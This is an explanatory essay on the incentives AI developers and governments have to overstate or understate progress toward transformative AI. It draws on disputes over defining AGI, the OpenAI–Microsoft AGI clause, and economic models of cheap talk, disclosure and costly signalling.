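# Why AI developers and governments overstate or understate how close transformative AI is

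## Who makes claims about AI progress, and what they stand to gain or lose

Much of what the public hears about how close artificial intelligence (AI) is to transforming society comes from the companies that build it and the governments that fund it, regulate it or compete over it. These companies and governments gain or lose depending on what their listeners believe. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ended a press briefing about a new model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI (artificial general intelligence) an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

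### What the words mean, and who chooses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes society or the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the idea of transformative AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and added a more concrete definition that an AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives change on that scale. It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half its wages in 2016. Or it could take the form of surveillance, weapons or something similar, advanced enough to drive the change directly.

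AI could be transformative without being AGI. An AI that only sped up scientific discovery might transform the economy and still fail at many things people find easy, and Karnofsky wanted a term that would cover that case. On a loose enough definition, AGI can also arrive without transforming the economy. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quoted Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who dates AGI to the first large language models. Agüera y Arcas co-wrote an essay in 2023 announcing that AGI had arrived, but no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed that year.

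There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could settle who is right. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there never will be one. The methods researchers have proposed measure different things. Google DeepMind's scheme grades systems on how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. It placed the leading language models of its day at the first level, "Emerging AGI". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses tests of human cognitive abilities and expressly excludes economic value. The researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills.

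In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used these and other definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definitions that count task performance. Aguilera Briones was the only person who chose and scored the definitions. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may have changed some of the results, but the definitions still measure different quantities.

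Wording shifts forecasts too. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that give 2047 as the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 as the date when the full automation of labour reaches even odds. An executive who quotes 2047 and a sceptic who quotes 2116 may therefore have no technical disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, traces much of the apparent disagreement about timelines to definitions, though it acknowledges that there are real empirical disputes.

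A speaker can switch between definitions of AGI to move the milestone without lying. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at "most economically valuable work", but the company has also described it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". If a system excelled at examinations but had replaced few workers, an OpenAI executive could truthfully call it AGI under the looser description and, the next day, say that it is not AGI under the charter.

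For some years, money depended on how OpenAI defined AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, an early investor that would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when that had happened. According to documents that came to light in December 2024, the two companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean the clause is dead. Brockman used the term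 "AGI" four months later, when doing so no longer cost anyone money.

Aguilera Briones concludes that whoever defines AGI decides when it has arrived. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further and calls the companies' definitions "political instruments". That may be too strong a description of their origins. OpenAI's charter wording was in place by March 2019, before Microsoft invested that July, so nobody wrote it with the contract in mind. But a company can later benefit from a definition it wrote in good faith.

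### What developers know and outsiders do not

A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, sees what the model can do well before the public does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should disclose about the models they run internally, and so shows what insiders know. They know how those models score on tests of AI research ability, how much more capable they are than the public versions, how long they work without a human steering them, and how many of the changes to the next model's training code a person reviews. They also know about work in progress, such as a large training run that will not yield a product for months. And they can see whether the company is moving chips and staff from serving customers to internal research, which is a sign of how fast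 AI is taking over that research.

Developers publish some of their internal data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its staff had become four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most advanced models, and least about those they do not release. Governments have somewhat better access than voters. British and American government testers, for instance, have examined non-public versions of safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI.

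The gap between the AI systems available internally and those released to the public may widen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. The sample was small and not random (182 people received invitations).

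This gives developers more of an advantage in knowing what AI can do now than in predicting what it will do later. A company knows last week's test results, but it has to judge how far those results are from AGI, and people who have worked inside the labs disagree about that. Most of the current lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas the former lab researchers had mixed views.

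### Who is listening

Speakers want different audiences to believe different things. In the table, "overstate" means presenting AI as more capable, or a milestone as nearer, than the speaker's evidence supports, and "understate" means the reverse.

| Audience | Usual speaker | Belief the speaker wants | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Developer | A milestone worth a fortune is near, and this company will reach it first | Overstate |
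| Customers | Developer | The product already does the job reliably | Overstate |
| Recruits | Developer | The decisive work is happening here and now | Overstate |
| Regulators | Developer | The models fall short of the level that calls for costly safeguards; or the danger justifies rules this company can easily meet | Either |
| Rival firms | Developer | The lead is too long to close; or there is nothing here to copy | Either |
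| Voters | Government | The country is winning and the spending is worth it; or jobs are safe and officials are in control | Either |
| Foreign governments | Government | Competing is hopeless; or there is no race and no need to respond | Either |

AI companies have a strong incentive to tailor their claims to investors because they need to raise large sums repeatedly. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs must raise another $20 billion every year, and that the key to doing so is "managing investor expectations and showing revenue growth". The effect of rivals is less predictable. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. A company that wants to avoid a race therefore has a reason to keep such a shift quiet, while one that hopes to discourage its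 rivals might advertise it.

A public statement about AI progress reaches investors, regulators and other audiences at once. An executive who publicly tells investors that a model can replace engineers is also telling regulators. In a private briefing to investors or a ministry, the speaker can tailor the claim to that audience.

### How a claim can mislead

People can usually mislead others about AI progress without saying anything false. A developer can publish only the tests its model passed, which makes the model look more capable than it is even if every score is accurate. A company that wants a regulator to relax can instead dwell on its model's silliest mistakes. An outright falsehood, such as an invented test score, is riskier because it leaves a record that somebody may later check. Even a complete set of scores can lead people to infer too much. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI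 evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence.

Flexible definitions, like selectively chosen numbers, can make AI progress look greater or smaller than it is. The same company can set a low bar for "AGI" when speaking to investors and a high bar for "dangerous" when speaking to legislators.

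Silence misleads people when they take it to mean that there is nothing to report. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for silence than for a claim, partly because the law allows so much of it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use their models, including in building other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what information about internal deployments a developer must disclose. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet, since rivals could learn from the details and admitting that models work with little human oversight could attract regulators. Some of the reasons are respectable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to withhold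 information to protect trade secrets.

When a company delays disclosing its progress, the truth does come out, but possibly after the decision it would have affected. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. During those months, the public judged the state of the art by an older model. Caution is an adequate explanation for that delay, but a company could use a similar one to withhold news of its progress until after a vote on a bill, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

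### Incentive, distortion and error

These incentives do not show that any particular speaker has distorted anything. A speaker has an incentive if they gain when others hold a certain belief, distorts if they say more or less than their evidence supports, and is in error if they are wrong about the world. Incentives are the easiest to establish, since funding rounds and pending bills are public. Distortion is much harder to establish because it depends on what the speaker knew at the time, which usually can be shown only through internal documents or insider testimony. Error can be established by waiting, as long as the definition of transformative AI stays the same.

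A chief executive who privately puts the chance of AGI by 2028 at 30 per cent but tells investors it is nearly certain is overstating it, even if AGI arrives in 2027 and the forecast proves right. A rival who sincerely believes the chance is 90 per cent and says so is not exaggerating, though the rival will have been mistaken or unlucky if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) warned governments in December that AI is advancing faster than safety, and asked them to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It added that governments should build on standards and practices already emerging in the industry. Companies that already follow those practices would presumably find such rules cheaper to comply with than newcomers would. That gives Microsoft an interest in the proposal, but it is not evidence that the warning is false or that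 Microsoft doubts it. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a criterion proposed by someone who profits from the result it gives is "not thereby false", though the author's lack of independence counts against using it as a public standard.

### Sincere belief and selection

People may sincerely believe claims that look biased. In a 2016 post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and named Dario Amodei as one of three technical advisers with whom he had discussed the question at length. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and now runs it. The estimate was Karnofsky's own and doesn't establish what Amodei believed, but the discussions show that Amodei took the subject seriously years before he had a company to raise money for. People inside the labs also cite experience. One told Field and colleagues that co-workers remember the arguments sceptics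 made two and four years earlier, and remember that "they just turned out to be false".

The choice of who goes into AI can skew the field's forecasts even if everyone is honest and nobody has special information. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, argues that people's views of AI timelines depend partly on traits such as general optimism, and that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field. Suppose that a thousand equally well-informed students guess the year AGI will arrive, and that their guesses spread evenly from 2030 to 2070. The average is 2050. If only those who guess a year before 2040 are excited enough to take jobs in AI, the average among AI researchers will be about 2035. AI Impacts thinks the real bias amounts to decades and is worse among researchers who work on AGI specifically. Interviewees told Field and colleagues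 about a similar pattern today, in which "deep believers" often leave universities for the frontier labs.

The public also sees only some of the forecasts people hold, and this selection can favor early dates. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect AI before 2050 will mention it and the rest will have no reason to, so a reader who collects predictions from the books will find only the early ones.

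Selection explains why people in AI companies tend to hold similar views, but it doesn't show whether those views are wrong. If AGI had arrived in 2033, the students who joined the field would have been closer to the truth than those who stayed out. Selection also doesn't rule out the influence of incentives, since people who have staked a career and a fortune on a belief may find it easy to keep holding it.

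AI labs and university researchers both face pressures that can affect what they say about AI progress, so the gap between their views is not a measure of hype alone. Some of the more sceptical interviewees said that labs have reason to over-promise because they answer to investors. But one interviewee said that an academic who raises the idea of runaway AI progress risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher said that academics fear losing funding over it. Besides these pressures and any exaggeration, the gap also reflects who joins each group and any evidence that only the labs have seen.

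## What can be learned from a speaker with an interest

Investors and regulators usually know that an AI developer gains when they believe it, so they discount what it tells them. Since the early 1980s economists have worked out how much listeners can still learn from such a speaker. It depends mainly on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's and on whether making a false claim harms the speaker. A chief executive loses nothing by saying that AGI is two years away, and nobody can check the claim at the time. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

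### When talk is cheap

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A speaker knows a fact that the listener doesn't, and sends a message about it. In the simplest version, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, and the listener starts out thinking every value is equally likely. Here the number stands for how close a developer is to AGI, from 0 (nowhere near) to 1 (already there). The listener wants a belief as close to the truth as possible. The speaker wants the listener's belief to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, b, the speaker's bias. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's belief and the belief that person wanted, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

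A developer with a bias of 0.1 wants investors to believe a figure 0.1 above the true one. If investors took every number at face value, a developer whose true figure is 0.5 would say 0.6. Investors who expect this subtract 0.1, so the developer says 0.7. As each side keeps adjusting to the other, investors soon can't learn anything from precise figures.

Vague claims can be more credible than exact ones. Suppose the developer only ever says "early" or "advanced", and investors take "early" to mean below 0.3 and "advanced" to mean above it. They then estimate the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 for "early" and 0.65 for "advanced". A developer at 0.2 would like them to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "early". A developer at 0.5 would like them to believe 0.6, so it truthfully says "advanced". A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally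 far from both estimates, so it doesn't care which word it uses. A developer below 0.3 would still like to exaggerate a little, but saying "advanced" would raise investors' estimate too far.

With more messages, the same test applies at every boundary between intervals. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, shows that each interval must then be wider than the one below it by 4b, where b is the bias. If there are N intervals and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b. This total must equal 1, so w can be positive only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. Two messages therefore need a bias below 0.25, three need one below about 0.083, and five need one below 0.025. At 0.25 or more, even two messages can't keep different meanings, and the listener learns nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*,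 found mistakes in the original proof that stable arrangements of this kind exist, but repaired the proof, so the theorem still holds.

The intervals widen towards the top of the scale, so the boldest claims are the least precise. In the example, "early" covers three tenths of the scale and "advanced" covers the rest. Smith, in *Cheap Talk*, a Stanford lecture on financial disclosure, points out that a firm in this model gives more precise information when it is doing badly. A developer that admits its model cannot yet run a project unaided may therefore tell people more exactly where it stands than one that announces an "AGI era". Smith also notes that the words are arbitrary, and firms could say "tea" and "coffee" if listeners knew which firms used which word. The meaning of "AGI" in a press briefing depends on the circumstances in which executives choose to use it.

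These limits are the best case, because there is always another equilibrium (a pattern from which neither side gains by departing alone) in which listeners ignore everything and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. AI companies' statements may also be less informative than the best case because the model assumes that the speaker wants to exaggerate only by a limited amount. A developer that always wanted investors to think it was further along than it is would use whichever word raised its valuation most. Investors would then learn nothing from its choice of word, so no word could raise the valuation. For its statements to be informative, something has to limit how much the developer wants to exaggerate, such as the risk that disappointed customers will leave. The model also assumes that the speaker knows the truth, but a developer can only guess when AGI will arrive, so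 even a perfectly believable forecast would convey only the company's opinion.

Comparing several speakers is of limited help. When two speakers know the same fact but have different biases, a listener can sometimes learn the whole truth by responding to any disagreement with an action both would dislike. Smith adds that the equilibrium this produces fails a test of stability. Rival AI companies also mostly know different facts, each about its own unreleased models, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is misreporting what it knows.

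A developer can be more informative when it has more than one thing to describe. Wolitzky retells an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, knows how much each is worth to a buyer, and cares only about selling one of them. Saying that both are excellent would be pointless, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, customers may learn something when a company says that its model is better at programming than at legal work, even if they rightly ignore its general praise. Wolitzky warns that the result may be fragile. The seller in the example doesn't care which good the buyer takes. Even a slight preference could lead a seller to recommend the good it would rather sell instead of the better one, and a company that earns more from programming tools would have such a preference.

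### One statement, two audiences

Investors are rarely a developer's only audience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed that when two groups hear the same statement and act on it separately, the presence of one can make the speaker more or less credible to the other. A firm wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Neither group should believe what the firm tells it in private, but both may believe a public statement, because a lie that helps the firm with one group hurts it with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In one-sided discipline, the speaker would be honest with one audience anyway, and that audience's presence makes the speaker honest with the other too. In what they call subversion, a second audience makes the speaker less credible. For example, someone writing a letter of recommendation may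 be less candid if the candidate is going to read it.

Their model has only two possible states of the world, so the speaker reveals either everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, instead put two audiences into the Crawford–Sobel model. A speaker who talks to each audience privately can tell it as much as if the other did not exist. In public, a speaker who cares equally about both behaves as though facing a single audience, with a bias equal to the average of the speaker's biases toward the two.

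Take a developer that would like investors to believe its AI is 0.30 further along than it is, and regulators to believe it is 0.26 less far along. Its biases are +0.30 and −0.26. Both are beyond the limit of 0.25, so it can tell neither audience anything in private. Now let it make one public statement, and let x be the amount by which listeners end up overestimating the truth. The developer's total loss is

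(x − 0.30)² + (x + 0.26)² = 2(x − 0.02)² + 0.1568.

The last number is the same whatever the developer says, so the developer chooses its words as if it wanted everyone to overestimate by 0.02. With that bias, 2N(N−1)b, which must be below 1, is 0.8 for five messages and 1.2 for six, so at most five are possible. They divide the scale at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. People who could learn nothing when the developer spoke to them separately can now tell which of five bands the true value is in, though the top band covers more than a third of the scale.

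The result depends on how much the developer cares about each audience. Goltsman and Pavlov show that, with squared losses, unequal concern turns the average into a weighted average.

| Weight the developer gives investors | Average bias | Messages possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 5 |
| 60% | 0.076 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.188 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.272 | None that conveys anything |

A company about to raise money probably gives more weight than usual to how investors will react to its public statements. If so, those statements become less informative just when investors most want to learn from them.

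Private briefings can remove the discipline on a developer's public statements altogether. If the developer shows investors its real test results under a confidentiality agreement, its public statements can no longer change their minds. The wish to impress investors then no longer keeps it from playing down its progress in public. Only regulators can still learn from the public statements, and the developer's bias towards them is −0.26, which is too large for them to believe anything in those statements.

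This happens only if the investors learn something from the private briefing. If the briefing is just more talk, a developer with a bias of 0.30 cannot tell them anything believable in it, and they still have reason to listen to its public statements. Goltsman and Pavlov point out that uninformative private messages leave the public equilibrium possible. Government testing could have the same side effect with the audiences reversed. If regulators learn the truth privately from their own tests, the company's public statements serve only to persuade investors, who should then ignore them. The regulators could make up for this by publishing their findings.

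Goltsman and Pavlov give a case in which a mixture of public and private messages conveys more than either kind alone. One audience shares the speaker's interests exactly and the other has a bias of 0.25. The speaker announces publicly whether the truth is above or below about 0.73, and privately gives the friendly audience the exact figure only when it is above. The other audience can believe the public announcement because the speaker tells the friendly audience nothing more when the figure is below.

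*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, provides some laboratory evidence that adding a second audience changes what speakers convey to the first. Volunteers played such games with payoffs that the experimenters had set, whereas an AI company's listeners have to guess at its biases. The guess matters because mutual discipline works only if the biases are opposed. A developer may want regulators to think its models are dangerous, so that they write rules it can meet and newcomers can't. If its biases are +0.30 and +0.26, they average 0.28, and a public statement conveys nothing, as is the case with private ones.

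For public statements to keep a developer honest, investors and regulators must also care about the same measure. Investors mostly want to know what a model can earn, while regulators want to know what harm it can do. A developer can say in one speech that its model is excellent at programming but very bad at designing pathogens, and so give each audience the impression the developer wants. Flexible definitions have the same effect because they let each audience read the same document differently.

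In these models the biases are given. Smith's lecture also works through Gigler's 1994 model, in which the biases follow from the firm's business. A firm knows how strong demand for its product is. It must raise a fixed sum by selling shares, and the more investors think it is worth, the smaller the stake it has to sell. But a rival that hears of strong demand will produce more and reduce the firm's profits. In private the firm would always tell investors that demand is strong and the rival that it is weak, so neither would learn anything. In public it can convey rough categories of demand, because a firm with strong demand will accept a more aggressive rival to keep more of its own shares, while a firm with weak demand prefers not to.

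Smith notes that such an equilibrium is sure to exist if the sum the firm needs lies in an intermediate range. Outside that range it may not exist, because a firm that needs almost no money thinks only of its rival, and a firm that needs a vast amount thinks only of investors. Frontier developers may well need a vast amount. Gigler's model also requires good news to provoke the rival, as it does in Ding's (2026) model of AI safety warnings in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. If news of a long lead makes competitors give up instead, the company has reason to exaggerate its lead to both investors and competitors, and the rival's presence does not restrain its claims.

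### Why listeners discount honest speakers too

Most corporate statements are not quite cheap talk, because inflating a figure takes effort and may bring a lawsuit or an embarrassing correction later. Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed that companies can inflate figures despite that effort and risk, even when nobody is fooled.

*Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang 2025) gives a simple model. A manager knows the firm's true value and reports a higher one. Inflating the report by b points costs the manager cb²/2, where c measures how costly lying is, so each extra point costs more than the last. Investors expect some inflation and subtract it. The manager treats that subtraction as fixed, so each extra point in the report still adds a point to the share price. The manager therefore inflates the report by 1/c, where the cost of another point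 equals the gain from it.

If c is 0.1, the inflation is 10 points. A developer whose model can do 50 per cent of some set of office tasks reports 60, and investors subtract 10 and correctly conclude 50. The developer has spent 5 points' worth of effort and risk and gained nothing. But if it had reported 50, investors would still have subtracted 10 and concluded 40. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. All managers would be better off if none inflated and investors believed them, but once investors believed them, each manager would have a reason to inflate.

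In Stein's own model, the inflation does harm because managers raise this year's earnings by giving up investments that would have paid off later. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be spending months tuning a model for a well-known benchmark when other research would have improved it more. Stein thought start-ups were less exposed to this problem because investors know that a young company's current earnings reveal little about its future. But AI developers may still be exposed, because investors who can't extrapolate from profits may extrapolate from demonstrations and test scores, which a company can also inflate.

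Listeners can subtract the right amount only if they know how much the speaker stands to gain. In 2000 Fischer and Verrecchia dropped that assumption. In the version of their model that Jiang teaches, managers differ in how much they care about the share price, and only the manager knows. Two companies might both report 60, one because the true figure is 60 and it has no need of money, the other because the true figure is 45 and it will run out of cash in the spring. Investors can correct for the average company but not for either of these. They respond by giving every report less weight. If V is the variance of the true value, M the variance of the managers' motives and w the weight investors give the report, then

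w = V / (V + (w/c)²M).

When investors know the motive exactly, M is zero and w is 1, so a report one point higher raises their estimate by a full point. With V and c both at 1 and M at 4, w falls to 0.5. Doubling c, the cost of lying, raises w to about 0.68. The uncertainty hurts an honest company, because investors credit it with only part of its good news and it can't prove that its motives differ from anyone else's.

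This fits AI developers fairly well. Outsiders can read about a funding round, but they don't know how badly the company needs it, or whether an executive had investors, recruits or a bill in the legislature in mind that day. Disclosing these incentives should help. Jiang cites a 2018 study by Ferri and colleagues of a 2006 American rule that made companies disclose more about how they pay executives. The results supported the prediction that investors respond more to earnings when they understand managers' incentives better. But *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) points out that inflating a report becomes more rewarding when investors respond more strongly to it. Publishing Sam Altman's or Dario Amodei's exact financial interests might therefore make their companies' statements both more informative and more inflated.

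A company may also be honest by a standard that only it can see. In *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026), speakers dislike departing from a private reference point, such as an internal score or a valuation model, rather than from the truth. A developer's in-house definition of AGI is much like such a reference point. Its executives may feel uneasy about announcing AGI before their own criterion is met and comfortable once it is, even if the criterion is poor. The paper finds that private reference points can improve communication, by giving different speakers different reasons to hold back, or worsen it, by pulling reports towards whatever is arbitrary in them. When speakers only slightly dislike departing from the reference point, there is an equilibrium in which listeners learn almost everything, though only from wildly inflated reports, so inflated language is poor evidence that listeners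 are learning nothing.

All of this assumes that listeners discount for exaggeration. Jiang remarks that the simple model, in which investors do this perfectly, doesn't seem to match the evidence. Readers of a newspaper interview are surely less practised at it than stock analysts. If only some listeners discount what they hear, an inflated claim misleads those who don't, and an honest claim leads those who do to underrate the company.

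### What silence should mean, and why it often doesn't

Some facts can be checked once a company publishes them. If outsiders can run the same test on the same model, the company may withhold its score but can't usefully lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. They conclude that all the information is disclosed under the right conditions, which is a much more optimistic result than Crawford and Sobel's.

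Suppose companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every company wants people to think its score is high. If people assumed that a silent company was average, they would credit it with 50, so every company above 50 would publish. The silent companies would then lie between 0 and 50, so people would credit them with 25, and every company above 25 would publish. This would repeat until only a company with the worst possible score had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. It implies that people should treat a company that hides a checkable result as though the result were terrible.

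Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure stops the process partway. If publishing costs 15 points in the same example, a company with a score of 30 is left with 15 after publishing. If every company below 30 stays silent, people credit a silent company with 15 too, so 30 is the dividing line. Companies with scores of 5 and 29 then look the same from outside, although the one with 29 isn't hiding anything shameful. At a cost of 50 or more, no company publishes.

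Disclosure can do AI developers serious harm, because competitors may learn from a detailed result which methods work, or attackers may learn where a model is weak. The companies with the most to report may also have the most to lose by disclosing it. If so, a laboratory could be silent because it is far ahead, and people who took its silence as a sign of failure would be wrong.

Dye pointed out in 1985 that a company may also be silent because it has no evidence to publish. Suppose half of all companies have run the test, and outsiders can't tell which. Some silent companies then have no result to report, so outsiders judge silence less harshly. In the example they credit a silent company with about 41, and any company that ran the test and scored less than that can hide among those that never ran it. If nine companies in ten had run it, the figure would drop to about 24, because evidence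 is harder to conceal when outsiders are more confident that it exists.

Outsiders often can't be confident of that with AI. They may not know that an unreleased model exists, let alone which tests its developer has run on it. The developer can also decide not to run a test whose result it doesn't want, and then truthfully say it has no results. Requiring companies to state which tests they had run, even without the scores, would remove much of this uncertainty.

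Unravelling also requires listeners to know which result a company would want to hide, and with AI companies they often don't. On a test of programming skill, it is a low score. A test of whether a model could help to make a biological weapon is harder to interpret, because a high score would worry regulators and might impress investors. If a company withholds such a result, a regulator may suspect that the model is dangerous, while an investor may suspect that it is weak. Neither can tell who is right without knowing which audience the company had in mind.

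Some published numbers can't be checked. Outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's figure for its staff's productivity, so it belongs with the claims that listeners discount, somewhere between cheap talk and proof.

### Claims that would be expensive to fake

When nobody can check a claim, a speaker can still back it by giving something up. Dean (2017) explains in *Cheap Talk*, a Columbia lecture, that this can work because the sacrifice is greater for speakers whose claim is false, so they have no reason to imitate those whose claim is true.

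A developer might tell a hospital that its model reads scans reliably and offer to pay compensation for every tumour it misses. Suppose the contract is worth $10 million, and the compensation would come to $1 million if the model is reliable and $15 million if it isn't. Only a developer that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its model is reliable would make the offer. A $2 million launch party would not persuade the hospital in the same way, because a developer that knew its model was unreliable would also pay for one to win the contract.

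Even a launch party can convey information if honest companies gain more from it. An unreliable product might earn $1 million before a hospital cancels, while a reliable one brings years of renewals, so a party that costs more than $1 million makes sense only for the company with the reliable product. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work by Austen-Smith and Banks, who showed that speakers may be able to convey more than talk alone allows if they can also publicly destroy some of their own money.

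It is hard to back a claim about AGI in this way because a contract needs a test for AGI, and there is no agreed test. OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft did attach consequences to declaring AGI, but they were unsuitable for this purpose because Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, would have borne most of the loss.

Spending on chips and data centres is better evidence than an interview, but it shows only that somebody expects a return. Much of the money comes from outside investors, who bear the loss if the executives are wrong, and a data centre can pay for itself by serving ordinary customers even if AGI never arrives. Listeners would have a better reason to believe in a company's stated technical target if an executive took, instead of a salary, shares that could not be sold for ten years and would become worthless if the company missed the target.

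## Why developers overstate how close they are

Frontier developers have to pay for chips, power and buildings years before they know what the resulting models will earn. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors on 26 August 2026 that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power now costs about $60 billion, twice as much as five years ago (NVIDIA, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Securing the land and power for it can take two or three years. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) puts all private investment in AI in 2022 at around $93.5 billion, enough for about one and a half such data centres.

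### What an early date is worth

Much of the money comes from outside the labs. *英伟达电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the same call, reports that Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs and is working with Blackstone, BlackRock and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from third parties. The labs also buy Nvidia's chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, but said the company doesn't see it that way. An analyst on the call put Nvidia's own commitments and guarantees at about $500 billion over the next several years. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) lists $279 billion for supplies and capacity alone.

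OpenAI ordered computing power without knowing whether it would earn enough to pay for it. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese report on a podcast interview Sam Altman gave in July 2026, says this uncertainty was the company's main worry in early 2025. Altman recalled that when OpenAI first approached cloud, chip and energy companies, nearly all of them called the plan crazy and said no industry worked that way.

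Investors in a frontier lab are mostly buying profits that don't exist yet, so the price they will pay depends on when they expect those profits. Suppose that a lab will be worth $2 trillion on the day it reaches AGI and nothing if it fails, that investors put its chance of success at one half, and that they want a return of 15 per cent a year. If they expect AGI in t years, the lab's value today is

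$2 trillion × 0.5 / 1.15^t.

That values the company at $327 billion if investors expect AGI in eight years and $658 billion if they expect it in three. To raise $60 billion for one data centre, the owners would give up about 18 per cent of the company in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. An executive who persuades investors that AGI will arrive five years sooner therefore halves the share the owners must give up, without claiming that the lab is more likely to succeed.

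Some valuations rest almost entirely on such expectations. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that a startup founded by Ilya Sutskever was valued at $30 billion with no product. Sutskever had left OpenAI the year before.

A bold forecast also helps a company sell its existing products. A business that expects one lab to pull ahead has a reason to build its software around that lab's models now, since switching later would be expensive. In January 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Futurism noted how well this fitted OpenAI's pitch to investors at the time, that it could build economically useful AI if it got enough money and computing power. The same forecast can attract recruits, since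 any shares they receive as pay will be worth more if it comes true.

Thais describes a "novelty trap", a term borrowed from the social scientist Steve Rayner. When money is plentiful but investors expect quick returns, researchers have an incentive to exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and play down its problems. Some companies have acted on this incentive. In 2015, the Chinese search company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, to use the inflated result in its marketing.

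### The declarations of 2026

In March 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang announced that "we've achieved AGI" and pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he also claimed an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. Nvidia gains a great deal if people use agents. Huang later told investors that an agent needs perhaps 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a person using a model directly.

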